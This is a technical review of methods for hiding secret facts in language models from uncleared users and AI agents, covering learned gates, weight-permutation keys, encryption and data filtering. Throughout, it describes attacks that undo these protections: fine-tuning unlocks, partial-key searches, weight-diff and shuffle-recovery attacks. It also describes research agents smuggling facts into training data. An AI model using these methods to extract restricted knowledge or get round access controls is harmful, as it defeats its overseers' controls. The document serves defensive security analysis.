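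Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that the best defences withstand only several hundred training steps when outsiders test them. Designers often report that their own defences withstand thousands or more. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) likewise describes TAR and a newer method, SEAM, as brittle against simple changes to the fine-tuning. Even a defence that lasted for thousands of steps might add little to the attacker's costs, since *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) estimates that an attack of that length may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

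TamperBench measures refusals of harmful requests, and its attackers could easily get harmful answers to train on. It therefore shows how easily training removes a model's tendency to refuse, but not how accurately the model then states a hidden fact. A gate like SudoLM's depends on the same tendency, and an attacker might weaken it with examples that contain none of the 40 facts. Deeb and Roger's results are better evidence of whether the model would then give the right figures.

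### Who can train the model

Someone who has stolen the weights can fine-tune them with no filter on the data. A gate trained into the weights probably makes a little extra work for this attacker at most.

Customers of a tuning service have less freedom. They upload examples, the provider trains a private copy of the model, and they can only send prompts to the result. The provider can screen the examples, add its own examples that teach refusal, and test the model before handing it over. Hossain and colleagues describe ways to evade screening, such as hiding a small share of harmful examples among harmless ones, or writing examples that look innocent to a filter. Screening would be especially hard for the laboratory, because a correct statement about a data mix looks like any other sentence about machine learning. A filter that could recognise the 40 facts would have to contain them, so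 it would need protection too.

Internal research agents may be the hardest to restrict, because training models is part of their job. An agent assigned to improve the laboratory's model at some kind of programming has a good reason to fine-tune it, and can usually write the training data and query the trained model. It could slip a few facts it already knew about the secret method into the data. These might have less effect in a large dataset than in Greenblatt and Roger's experiments, which repeated a small set of examples many times, but an agent that sets up its own training runs could repeat its examples too.

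Every copy that an agent fine-tunes from the gated model also contains the 40 facts, behind a gate that nobody has tested since the fine-tuning. A laboratory with hundreds of these copies would have to guard each one as carefully as the original. It would be safer to let uncleared agents fine-tune only weights that lack the facts, such as a variant trained on filtered data or a model with the relevant module deleted. Roland and colleagues found that models with the module deleted resisted fine-tuning on 512 passages better than unlearned models did. Keys that rearrange the weights must also withstand this kind of attack.

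### Harmless training that weakens the gate

The gate can also fail without an attack. Fine-tuning on harmless data changes many of the weights that refusal depends on, and nothing in that data rewards the model for continuing to refuse.

In TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned the instruct version of Llama 3 8B on harmless data. Its average score for compliance with harmful requests was then 0.35, compared with about 0.85 after deliberate attacks. One defence, called CRL, lowered the score after harmless fine-tuning to 0.26 but made almost no difference against deliberate attacks. These figures overstate the damage from a typical accident, because the researchers picked the most damaging of 40 settings each time, whereas a developer would choose settings for other reasons. But a laboratory whose agents run hundreds of fine-tuning jobs will also use many different settings, some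 of which may be damaging.

As a check, Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned their locked models on answers from the weak model, which they already imitated without the password. On two of the four tasks, this slightly raised the number of correct answers. The effect was strongest after unusually long training, but it means that even data chosen to match the locked behaviour can weaken the lock.

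Li, Zhao and colleagues found that routine training can also stop the trigger from working. The laboratory would learn of that quickly, because locked-out users would complain. A leak could go unreported, though, because an uncleared agent may not know that the answer it received was secret. The laboratory would therefore need to repeat its leak tests, including a trial fine-tuning attack, after every update.

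## Keys that act on the weights instead of the prompt

Light fine-tuning can open a gate that depends on a key in the prompt, so some newer designs take the credential out of the input. The key instead specifies how to change the weights before the model runs, so that the same prompt goes through a different calculation. Typing the key into the prompt would not help an uncleared user who learned it, because the model was never trained to respond to it.

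Guo, Wu and Weinberger (2020), in *On Hiding Neural Networks Inside Neural Networks*, built an early version of a key that acts on the weights. They worried that a spy could smuggle a stolen model out of a company by hiding it inside a harmless one. They trained one set of weights to do one image-recognition task in its normal order and another after a secret shuffle. Sharing the weights reduced accuracy only slightly. A network trained only to classify the CIFAR-10 photographs got 94.45% right, compared with 93.83% when the same weights also did three other tasks, each with its own shuffle.

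In June 2026, El Feghali, Patel and colleagues applied the idea to language models in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*. They call the result a Tiered Language Model and intend it for open release. Everyone downloads the same file, but only people with the key can use the private part.

### Swapping neurons between layers

Each layer of a language model contains attention heads and neurons, small units that each add something to the numbers passing through. The key is a list of swaps, each of which exchanges two neurons or two attention heads from different layers. The swaps move the weights inside each unit without changing their values.

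Suppose a toy model has two layers with one neuron each and works on a single number x. Each neuron has three weights, w, b and a, and adds a × max(0, wx + b) to x. The first neuron has w = 1, b = 0 and a = 1, so it doubles any positive number. The second has w = 0, b = 3 and a = 1, so it adds 3. The key says to swap them:

| Arrangement | Input | After layer 1 | After layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
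| Public | 5 | 10 | 13 |
| Keyed | 5 | 8 | 16 |

The file holds the same six numbers in both cases. Applying the key a second time restores the public arrangement. McGill-NLP's *TLM-70M*, the description published with one of the real models, confirms that those models' keys work the same way.

A developer can't add such a key to a finished model. When El Feghali and colleagues randomly swapped 5% of the weights of Qwen3-8B, its score on the MMLU exam fell from 74.7% to 50.8%. Instead, the developer has to train both arrangements of the weights from the start, in two stages.

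Let θ be all the weights, S the roughly 5% that the key moves, and R the rest. K(θ) is the model with the key applied. The loss ℓ(θ; D) is the average of −log p over text from D, where p is the probability that the model gives to the actual next token. The first stage uses only public text. Training changes the weights along these gradients, the directions in which the loss changes fastest:

for S: ∇ℓ(K(θ); public)

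for R: ½ ∇ℓ(θ; public) + ½ ∇ℓ(K(θ); public)

Training never adjusts S to help the public arrangement, so that arrangement comes to rely mainly on R. This prepares it for the second stage, in which the developer freezes R and trains S on the private data with the key applied:

L(S) = ℓ(K(θ); private) + β × KL(p₀ ‖ p)

Here p₀ is the public arrangement's prediction on public text before this stage, and p is its prediction now. KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they match. El Feghali and colleagues set β to 0.1.

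Unlike SudoLM, the public arrangement never trains on questions about the secret, so it has no learned refusal for a jailbreak to get past.

### What the key unlocked, and what it cost

El Feghali and colleagues tested the method on models with 180 million and 650 million weights. They trained the larger one on 4 billion tokens of Spanish. It got steadily better at predicting Spanish with the key but didn't improve without it. Its English stayed about the same either way.

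They also trained the larger model to follow instructions. Over 500 steps, the keyed arrangement's win rate, judged by another model, rose from about 50% to more than 85%, while the public arrangement's fell to about 15%. These figures add up to about 100%, so they probably come from comparing the two arrangements with each other. In that case, the public arrangement may not have got worse.

The test closest to the laboratory's problem used 400 invented people, each with an age, a profession, a hobby and a salary. After about 25 passes through the data, the 180-million-weight model recalled everything correctly with the key and gave no correct answers without it.

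The design can also have several levels. The researchers gave one model three keys, for German, Turkish and Spanish, and each higher level also applied the keys of the levels below it. The public arrangement's loss changed by less than 0.005 throughout. Cumulative levels suit an organisation with ranks, but not a laboratory with two secret projects whose teams shouldn't see each other's facts.

For the main models, training ran both arrangements at every step, which roughly doubled the computation. In a separate trial with a 180-million-weight model, running the keyed arrangement only once every 20 steps worked nearly as well and added about 5%. The public arrangement also needed about 6% more steps than an ordinary model to reach the same loss, so a public model of equal quality takes about 11% more computation in total. The researchers don't report attacking the version that ran the keyed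 arrangement less often.

### Three attacks by someone with the weights

An open release gives every attacker the weights, so El Feghali and colleagues tested three attacks on the 180-million-weight model that had learned the biographies:

| Attack | What the attacker had | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the public arrangement | 200 of the 400 biographies, up to 100 passes through them | No exact recall of the other 200 |
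| Applying part of the key | A random 5% to 100% of the swaps, with 100 random draws at each size | Near-zero recall up to 90% of the swaps, then a steep rise |
| Looking for unusually small weights | The number of units that the key moves | About 54% of the chosen units were right, with no pairings |

The first result differs sharply from that for password-locked models, which a few demonstrations could often unlock. Here, fine-tuning would have to make the public arrangement of units perform a calculation that works only when the units are arranged differently, but gradient descent changes the values of weights without moving them.

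But the test could miss a small leak. A model scored only if its most likely continuation was the exact answer, such as a salary of $83,472. Two control models that had never seen the biographies also scored zero on the held-out people, so a slight preference for the right salary wouldn't have shown up. Deeb and Roger's four-option questions would have been more sensitive, which matters because an agent that can ask thousands of yes-or-no questions needs only a slight preference to find the answer. The researchers also report only one way of fine-tuning, whereas TamperBench tried 40 settings for each attack.

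The second result is a clear improvement on keys in the prompt, where a few correct tokens might be enough. Knowing 85% of the swaps was almost as useless as knowing 5%, so a log that exposed part of the key wouldn't immediately expose the biographies. But an attacker with 90% of the swaps could search for the rest, or fine-tune the partly rearranged model on the facts they already had, and the tests covered neither attack.

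For the third attack, the researchers ranked the units in each layer by the size of their weights, because training on the private data had left many of the moved neurons with smaller weights than the rest. The method was about as accurate on the Spanish model (52%) but less accurate on the three-level model (41% at best). El Feghali and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to the additional levels. However, only the two-level models had a small penalty on the weights in S, which may explain part of the difference.

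The moved units are easier to find if the developer publishes versions of the model from both before and after the second stage. That stage changes only S, so an attacker can find weights in S by subtracting one version from the other and seeing which weights differ. The attacker would then know which units the key moves, but not which ones to swap with each other.

### Finding the pairs

If a model has N units and the key makes k swaps, the number of possible keys is:

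M = N! / ((N − 2k)! × 2ᵏ × k!)

For 100 neurons and 10 swaps, the formula gives about 3.5 × 10²⁹ combinations, and real models have far more of both. This count includes swaps within a layer, which the real keys don't use. Guo and colleagues proved that deciding whether any shuffle of a network reaches a given score on a task is NP-complete, so no known efficient method works in every case. But that result concerns the hardest cases, and the shuffle in a particular trained model could be much easier to find.

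A large number of possible keys gives little protection if an attacker can tell that a guess is partly right. In *Attack on a PUF-based Secure Binary Neural Network*, Basak, Patil and colleagues (2025) broke a lock on a small network that reads handwritten digits. Its 256-bit key determined which neighbouring columns of weights to swap. The researchers tried each bit both ways on 5,000 labelled images and kept the value that gave more correct readings. They recovered 85% of the bits in about seven minutes, raising the network's accuracy from 58% to 93%, close to its original 96%.

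That lock was a much easier target, because the attacker already knew the pairs and only had to find which ones to swap. Still, a similar search might work on a Tiered Language Model. The keyed arrangement also learned ordinary English, so an attacker can score a guess by how well the rearranged model predicts English, without knowing any of the secret. The scores could be hard to interpret, since the public arrangement already predicts English well. El Feghali and colleagues measured how many biographies a partial key recovered, but not how well the model predicted English with a partial key. They list structured searches among the attacks they didn't try, and they offer no cryptographic proof.

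Related copies of a model can also reveal the shuffle. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on ArrowCloak, which disguises and shuffles a model's weights so that an untrusted chip can run it. The attack removed the disguise and matched the protected model's weights to those of the public model from which it had been fine-tuned, recovering 99.92% to 100% of the shuffle.

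A developer of a Tiered Language Model could accidentally make this sort of attack possible by publishing the keyed arrangement before it learns anything private. The arrangement is already a good English model at that stage, and the developer might think it safe to release. Comparing it with the public arrangement from the same point in training would reveal every swap.

### Scrambling and encrypting

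K-OTG, which Khan published in December 2025, leaves the weights in order and scrambles what the model computes. Just before the output layer, the model has a row of numbers h, its hidden state, from which that layer calculates the scores for the next token. K-OTG's software multiplies h by a matrix:

T = P S H₁H₂H₃

P reorders the numbers, S flips some of their signs, and each H reflects them. All these steps are exactly reversible. With the right key, the software applies the inverse T⁻¹, which cancels the scrambling, and the model answers normally. For each request, the software derives a new T from a secret on the server.

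Llama 3.2 3B had a perplexity of 31 with the key and 1.25 million without it. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among at each step. Giving every token in Llama's vocabulary the same probability would produce a perplexity of about 128,000, so the scrambled model did worse than guessing at random. The method slowed the models by about 40%, which Khan attributes mostly to an unoptimised implementation.

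Khan describes K-OTG as access control rather than cryptographic secrecy, and assumes that nobody can remove the scrambling code. Anyone who has the weights file can remove that code, which leaves a working model protected by at most a learned gate with a key in the prompt. K-OTG therefore protects a model from customers who use it through a service, but not from someone who has the file.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SECNEURON*, encrypt part of the file. They run text from several subjects through the model and measure how active each neuron is. The score of neuron n for subject t is:

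score(t, n) = I(t, n) − λ × (the highest I(t′, n) for any other subject t′)

I is the neuron's average activity, and λ sets how much its use in other subjects lowers its score. The highest-scoring neurons for each subject get their own encryption keys, and a policy determines who can obtain them, such as licensed hospitals for the medical keys. The user's software removes the neurons it can't decrypt and runs the rest.

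In OPT-6.7B, locking health reduced the share of correctly predicted tokens in health texts from 47.2% to 25.7%. Accuracy on each of the four other subjects fell by less than half a percentage point. Locking was less effective in Gemma-2 27B, which in one test still predicted 50.8% of code tokens correctly with code locked, down from 82.0%. Without any keys, neither model predicted any tokens correctly.

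Wang and colleagues say that breaking the encryption would require trying 2¹²⁸ keys, but the published algorithm generates 64-bit keys, which would reduce the number to 2⁶⁴. The encryption itself should hold with 128-bit keys. The choice of neurons is more doubtful, because the security proof covers only what the developer encrypted. If the unencrypted neurons contain some trace of a fact, every user has access to it. The researchers didn't test whether fine-tuning a partly decrypted model restores knowledge of a locked subject.

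SecNeuron also advises against separating subjects as similar as Python and Java programming. The laboratory would need a much finer separation, since its 40 facts are a tiny part of what the model knows about training models. SecNeuron does handle separate projects better than a ranked series of keys, because each project could have its own policy, and two users who pooled their keys would unlock only their own two subjects.

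### How close these designs come to a separate variant

For someone who can only send prompts, a Tiered Language Model comes fairly close to the strict standard, because the public arrangement was never trained on the 40 facts and no prompt can apply the key. It falls short because the public arrangement uses the weights in S, whose values depend on the secret, so its outputs may depend on the secret too. The penalty keeps that effect small on a sample of public text, but does not guarantee that it stays small for other prompts.

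The gap is wider for a weight-holder. A separate variant's file contains nothing to recover, while all of these designs put the secret into the file in some form:

| Design | What the file contains | What protects it from someone with the file | Replacing the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| SudoLM | A working model that knows the secret | A learned refusal | Retrain the gate |
| K-OTG | A working model that knows the secret | At most a learned refusal, once the scrambling code is gone | New server secret, and new fine-tuning if the key is in the prompt |
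| SecNeuron | A model with some neurons encrypted | Encryption, if the developer chose the right neurons | Encrypt again and send out a new file |
| Tiered Language Model | A working public model with the secret's weights out of order | The difficulty of finding the swaps | Pretrain again |

Tiered Language Models probably offer the best combination of a usable public model and resistance to fine-tuning, but the evidence comes from very small models. The largest has 650 million weights, and the attacks were tested on one with 180 million. With the key, the larger model completed the Spanish for "The capital of Spain is" with "one of the cities in the province of Madrid". Nobody has shown that the two arrangements of the weights stay separate in a model strong enough to do research.

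Withholding the weights would remove more of the risk. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) describes ADALOC, which keeps the most important weights in a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer's hardware, so that the distributed file lacks their values. Without them, the network's accuracy falls almost to chance, so ADALOC is unsuitable for giving uncleared users a good model. A removable module also allows weights to be withheld, but leaves the rest of the model working.

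### If the key leaks after release

*A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a statement by the AI laboratory Thinking Machines, calls the release of a model's weights irreversible. Leaking the key to an open model would be irreversible too. The key for the 180-million-weight model could fit into about 6 kilobytes, small enough to paste into a message. Anyone with the weights and the key could unlock the private part on their own computer, where the developer has no usage logs and can't block them. McGill-NLP publishes TLM-70M with its key for research, and a few lines of code switch between the two arrangements.

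With a hosted model, the developer can reject a leaked key the same day and replace the weights later. A new key for a Tiered Language Model requires pretraining from scratch, because both arrangements must be trained together. A developer could prepare several keys in advance, as in the three-level experiment, and save some for later secrets. That would protect new facts, but the old ones would remain readable in every copy already downloaded. The secrecy also has to last as long as the facts matter, since an attacker can store the file and wait for a better way to find the swaps.

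The laboratory does not need to publish its weights. If it kept them in-house, the design would add some protection against theft, because an agent that copied the stored file would still need the key. But the machines that serve the cleared team must run the model with its weights in keyed order, so a copy taken from their memory would work without the key.

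## Variants that never learned the secret

All the designs so far store the secret in the model's weights and control who can retrieve it. With a separate variant, uncleared users get a model that never learned the secret. The laboratory can make one by filtering the training data, by branching from a clean model, or by having an old model that knows the secret teach a new one that doesn't. The choice depends mostly on whether its existing models have learned the secret.

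### Filtering the training data

Data filtering removes chosen material from a model's training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered out biology that could help someone make a weapon. They used a language model to list telltale terms from 24,453 specialist documents. Software kept any document with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total. A small classifier could then identify which of the rest to drop. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

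Filtering by a word list works for virology, which has its own vocabulary, but it would work badly for the laboratory, because thousands of public documents discuss data mixes in the same words as the secret ones. The laboratory knows where its own documents came from, so it can instead leave out every file from the secret project, regardless of content, and keep all public text. Selecting by source also keeps the choice of public documents independent of the secret, as the strict standard requires.

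### Branching from a clean base

The laboratory's 40 facts are probably newer than its main model. Suppose that model finished training in March and the small team worked out its method in June. The March weights can't contain the method, so there is nothing to filter or unlearn. The laboratory can give the March weights to uncleared users as they are and teach the 40 facts only to a copy.

Roland and colleagues tested this approach on whole subjects. They trained a base model with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of general text, then made branches for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, using about 40 million tokens for each. They mixed general text into the later training to preserve the branches' general ability. Some branches were full copies of the model and others were LoRA adapters on a shared base. Both kinds had nearly the same abilities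 and limitations as models trained from the start on general text plus one subject.

Forty short facts are much less to learn, and fine-tuning can teach facts of this kind reliably, as it did with TOFU's invented authors. The cleared team's model is less certain to reason well with the facts. Roland and colleagues measured how well their models predicted text, which doesn't show how well a model applies what it has learned to a new problem.

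Performance also generally fell when the researchers switched on more than one adapter, so someone cleared for two secret projects might need another branch trained on both.

The clean base also goes out of date. By the time the laboratory trains its next model, it will have a year of code, notes and agent transcripts that mention the method. The laboratory must exclude these by source from the new base, and from every update to the uncleared variant in the meantime, and train only the cleared branch on them. If the March model was trained on internal notes, it may already contain information about the early experiments that led to the method.

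### Unlearning, then distilling

Sometimes a model has already learned what the laboratory wants to restrict, perhaps because the laboratory trained on all its notes and only later decided that 40 of the findings were sensitive. Unlearning alone often leaves facts that fine-tuning can recover. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, follow it with distillation, in which a "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a "teacher":

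1. They apply unlearning to the old model until it no longer shows the unwanted knowledge. This model becomes the teacher.
2. They create a student of the same design with random weights.
3. They run ordinary text through both models and train the student to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token.

For a text x and possible next tokens y, the student's loss is:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y | x) log [p(y | x) / q(y | x)]

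Here p is the teacher's probability and q the student's, and the sum runs over all tokens y. The student never receives the teacher's weights, so any knowledge in them that never affects the teacher's predictions has no influence on the student.

An experiment with Korean shows why starting from random weights matters. Lee and colleagues trained one small model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained two students to copy the English-only model, one starting from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. Both matched the English-only model's outputs almost perfectly. But when the researchers fine-tuned them on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual student learned it much faster, while the other learned at about the same speed as the English-only model. The formerly bilingual student's weights had kept something that made Korean easier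 to learn, even though its outputs no longer showed it.

Distilling from models that had gone through real unlearning also slowed relearning considerably, in some cases almost to the rate of a model that had never seen the material. The size of the effect depended on the teacher model. In an arithmetic test, one unlearning method removed multiplication and division less cleanly and damaged addition and subtraction more, and the student distilled from the resulting model resisted relearning less well.

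Training a student from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried starting from a damaged copy of the teacher:

θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβN

θ is the teacher's weights, N is random noise, α sets how much of the old model to destroy and β scales the noise. With α at 0.6, the student starts with each old weight shrunk to 40% of its value, plus some noise. More damage gave more resistance but took more training to repair. At its strongest setting, the method matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computation.

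On Gemma 2 2B, a model that people use, the method made hazardous knowledge slower to relearn but lowered the MMLU score by nearly 5%. The researchers suspect they trained the student model too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original training did.

This route gives the laboratory a weaker guarantee than branching. The teacher's weights depend on the secret, and if its outputs still slightly favor the right data mix over a wrong one, the student can learn that bias. A student that starts from a damaged copy also inherits part of the old weights, so the laboratory would have to test the student for leaks.

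### How well absence withstands fine-tuning

O'Brien and colleagues ran the best-known test of filtering, training models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without the filter. The strictest version of the filter skipped the classifier and dropped every document that the word list flagged, a little over 8% of the main training set.

The researchers then tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option questions about weapons-related biology. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this test, so they discarded questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also used a second version, in which the model had to rate each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on the second version. They showed no clear loss of general ability.

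The researchers next fine-tuned the models on papers about the missing subjects, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with circuit-breaking or a related defence. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit-breaking but did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the missing subjects. The Wikipedia result may matter more to a laboratory whose agents fine-tune models every day, because a variant without the secret has no gate for routine training to weaken.

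Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, found a smaller effect at Anthropic. They used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on hazardous multiple-choice questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing scores 25%, with no significant drop on tests of harmless abilities. Measured against guessing, the reduction is:

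(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 33%

Two thirds of the model's advantage over guessing remained after filtering. It may have come from harmful documents that the classifier missed, or from ordinary chemistry and biology that helps with the same questions. Chen and colleagues didn't test fine-tuning.

The researchers found that a filter's accuracy on sample documents poorly predicts what a model will learn. Their most accurate classifier scored 0.96 out of 1 on artificial test documents, but a model trained on data filtered with it as a second check did slightly better on the hazardous questions than a model trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real training documents differed too much from the artificial ones.

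Work in 2026 confirms that filtering protects better than unlearning, though the amount of protection varies enormously. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) removed medical knowledge from models with up to 1.8 billion weights. Filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents did less damage to the models' knowledge of biology, which the researchers wanted to keep. Restoring the medical knowledge in the largest model took 13 times as much fine-tuning text as it did after unlearning. The laboratory could use the same method to cut one sensitive line from an otherwise useful file.

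Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also kept medicine out of a model with about a billion weights by filtering whole documents from its training data. Training it on around 100,000 tokens of medical papers, the length of a short book, was enough for it to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues' attack used about 3,000 times as much text. However, *DETER* measured text prediction, while *Deep Ignorance* measured answers to questions. Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered model was also much smaller, so it probably knew less medicine and was easier to match. But they let the attacker use the best learning rate for each model, while O'Brien and colleagues used one rate throughout, so a better-tuned attack might have undone *Deep Ignorance*'s filter sooner.

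Glarou and Jaggi made relearning much slower. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one that made the model worse at predicting medical documents from the filtered-out set. The attacker then needed about 2.1 million tokens, 20 times as many as before, and the model's general ability barely changed.

The laboratory should be wary of this improvement. Training a model against the secret documents makes its weights depend on them, so the variant no longer meets the strict standard and could contain traces of the secret. The same objection applies to teaching the variant false versions of the facts. O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on biology papers rewritten to contain false information, and this often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions.

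### What the attacker has to bring

Filtering is cheap to undo in absolute terms. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models on non-viral protein sequences. Fine-tuning on the missing viral sequences restored nearly all the lost performance, and cost less than $80 for the largest model, which has 3 billion weights. They estimate that reversing *Deep Ignorance*'s filter would cost less than $100.

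Both figures assume that the attacker already has the missing data, which is reasonable for viral proteins because most are in public databases. O'Brien and colleagues think that getting good data could be the main obstacle for weapons-related biology, since WMDP's questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce. For the laboratory, the missing data is the secret itself, so anyone who could write a training set stating all 40 facts would not need to extract them from a model.

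Suppose an agent has learned 32 of the 40 facts and wants the other eight. If it fine-tunes a gated model on the 32, the model may start answering questions about the other eight because the answers are already in its weights, as happened with Deeb and Roger's unlearned models. If it fine-tunes a clean variant on the same 32 facts, the variant learns those and still guesses at the rest, like Deeb and Roger's control model.

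The protein models followed this pattern too. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some virus families from the training data, the models mostly got worse at those families and not at others, so training on one family didn't make up for missing data on another.

Skills are harder to withhold. In one test, models predicted how mutations affect a protein and were scored by how well their rankings agreed with laboratory measurements. Fine-tuning a filtered model on measurements from permitted, non-viral proteins closed 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model on viral ones, though the unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed ahead. Practice on permitted material can restore part of a missing skill, but it can't supply an arbitrary figure. Some of the 40 facts, such as the data proportions, are mostly arbitrary, while others, such as when in training to change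 a setting, may partly follow from general skill at training models.

A thief who had stolen the team's notes could fine-tune a clean variant on them and get an assistant that discusses the secret method fluently. This would make the leak more useful to the thief, but the variant wouldn't have caused it, because the secret would already have leaked with the notes.

### How the secret gets back in

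A filter can miss documents. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, learned some basic French from short phrases quoted in its English training documents. They warn that very capable models may learn a dangerous ability from the few samples a filter misses. Roland and colleagues found that filters also become much less effective when many documents lack labels. In the laboratory, the data mix might appear as a default value in a program, a comment in the code or a line in an agent's error log. A search for "70% web text" would miss a setting that reads 0.7, which is another reason to exclude material by project instead of by content.

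A model can also infer a fact that no document states. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested this by fine-tuning language models on scattered hints. One model, fine-tuned only on distances between an unnamed city and known ones, could state that the city was Paris. Models made such inferences in a range of tasks, but unreliably, especially when the models were smaller or the patterns more complex. Something similar may happen in genome models. *ViroBench* (2026) reports that one trained without any viral sequences remained highly competitive at classifying viruses, apparently because the genomes of other organisms contain the remains of old viral infections.

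The laboratory's equivalent would be a storage log that records how many tokens each training run read from each source. The log doesn't describe the secret method, but dividing two of its numbers gives the data mix. If the variant trains on that log, its weights depend on the secret, and the laboratory has broken the strict standard without noticing. The standard does allow the variant to infer the secret from public research.

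Wider filtering catches more of these traces but also removes more of what uncleared agents need for their work. Anthropic acknowledges that some abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly. Forty specific facts should be easier to separate than skill at training models, which the laboratory wants all its research agents to have.

Finally, the prompt itself can contain the secret. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that were hard for non-experts but trivial for anyone with the relevant paper's abstract. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract. Circuit-breaking helped to prevent this, but no defence they tested withstood an attacker who combined fine-tuning with a supplied passage. In a later post, O'Brien called filtering alone insufficient for models with openly released weights and predicted that even aggressive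 filtering wouldn't remain effective as models improve.

That warning concerns knowledge an attacker can find elsewhere and give to the model. An uncleared agent can't give the model the secret data mix unless the agent already has it. The danger inside a laboratory is a search tool that gives the agent access to files it shouldn't see. If an uncleared agent can search the secret team's files, it can look up the facts there, and filtering the model achieves nothing.

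### Can a strong model work the secret out for itself?

A more serious objection is that a capable agent can rediscover the method without the laboratory's documents, by reading the public literature and running experiments. No filter can prevent this without making the model worse at research. A gated model could also rediscover the method, and its refusals would show where to look, so the objection counts against secrecy in general more than against separate variants.

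Several recent tests measure how well agents rediscover things. *FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gave agents only the research question behind a published machine-learning study, and they had to design the experiments, run them and draw conclusions. The best agent scored below 50 out of 100 for agreement with the study's findings, and results varied widely between runs. The agents used models such as GPT-5, which is now more than a year old, so current agents may well do better.

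*MLS-Bench* (2026) gave agents 140 tasks that required a better general method instead of a better score on one dataset, and found that the agents were far from reliably matching methods designed by people. In *EurekaBench* (2026), agents built models that predicted the data well, but they fell well short of scientists at deriving insights from the data. Owen and Bye's agents fell far short of the training method they had to match.

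Agents are much better at tuning. In June 2025, *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and Jiang, 2025) reported that agents struggled to reproduce known ways of training a small language model faster, even with detailed hints. By February 2026, an AI system called Aster had set a new record in the competition those tasks came from. *Aster* (2026) reports that the system cut the training time from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds in eight rounds, mainly by making low-level code use memory more efficiently. It was the third AI system to improve the record.

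*The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) gives an example closer to the laboratory's secret. An agent ran repeated experiments on a small language model and wrote down 31 lessons, including the best batch size, when to lower the learning rate and which designs made the model worse. A laboratory might well keep such a list secret.

The agent found settings for its own model, which had 81 million weights and trained for about 2,720 steps. The laboratory's settings are for a far larger model trained on different data, and the best values can change with scale. Testing the laboratory's settings directly would take large training runs, which an uncleared agent couldn't easily start unnoticed. So the agent's result doesn't show that exact settings are easier to rediscover than general ideas.

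Experiments also can't easily single out the laboratory's figure from others that work about as well. Suppose that changing the share of web text from 70% to 65% lowers a test score by 0.1 points, while repeated runs of the same mix vary with a standard deviation of 0.3. For the difference to stand out by two standard errors, the number of runs n of each mix must satisfy:

0.1 = 2 × 0.3 × √(2/n), which gives n = 72

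An agent would need 144 runs to tell two neighbouring options apart. It could find a good mix much sooner, which may be all a rival wants, but the exact figure would remain secret.

Failed experiments are protected by the computing needed to repeat them. An agent can discover that a variation fails by trying it, but the knowledge is valuable mostly because it saves others that computing. If each failure took the laboratory a week of computing at full scale, rediscovering ten of them would take about ten weeks of the same computing. Small experiments could rule out some variations with less computing, but not those that fail only in large models.

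General ideas are the hardest to keep secret in the long run, so the laboratory should expect the idea behind its method to stay secret for less time than the details. An idea such as "mix in more code late in training" can be stated in one sentence, may follow from published work, and often shows some benefit in a small experiment. Somebody outside the laboratory may publish it. Agents are still weak at finding new methods unaided, but each generation of models may be better at it, and this is the ability most likely to change what a laboratory can keep secret.

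It could measure the risk. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) describes a suitable test, which gives agents the research questions and experimental set-ups from leading conference papers, withholds the findings, and scores how many the agents recover. The cleared team could do the same with its 40 facts, giving copies of the uncleared variant the question behind each fact and a realistic computing budget. Facts that the copies found quickly would need less protection, since other laboratories' agents could find them too. The copies would have to be isolated, because the questions alone reveal what the team is working on.

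### Keeping the secret out of every model

The laboratory can also leave the 40 facts out of all its models, including the cleared team's, and supply them only through permission-checked documents added to cleared prompts. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this for models offered as a service. They found that filtered models can still use whatever they read, and they point out that this weakness becomes an advantage when the provider controls what each user's model can read.

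Everyone can then share one set of weights. Stealing or fine-tuning the weights reveals none of the facts. The laboratory can withdraw a person's access at once, correct a fact by editing a file, and give each project its own list of readers. Someone who works on two projects gets both sets of documents without another branch. For uncleared users, the system meets the strict standard as long as the shared model is clean and the permission check works.

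The software should check which files an agent may read before it searches, and then search only those. If it searches all documents and then hides the forbidden ones, an uncleared agent may still learn something from the number of results or the time the search takes.

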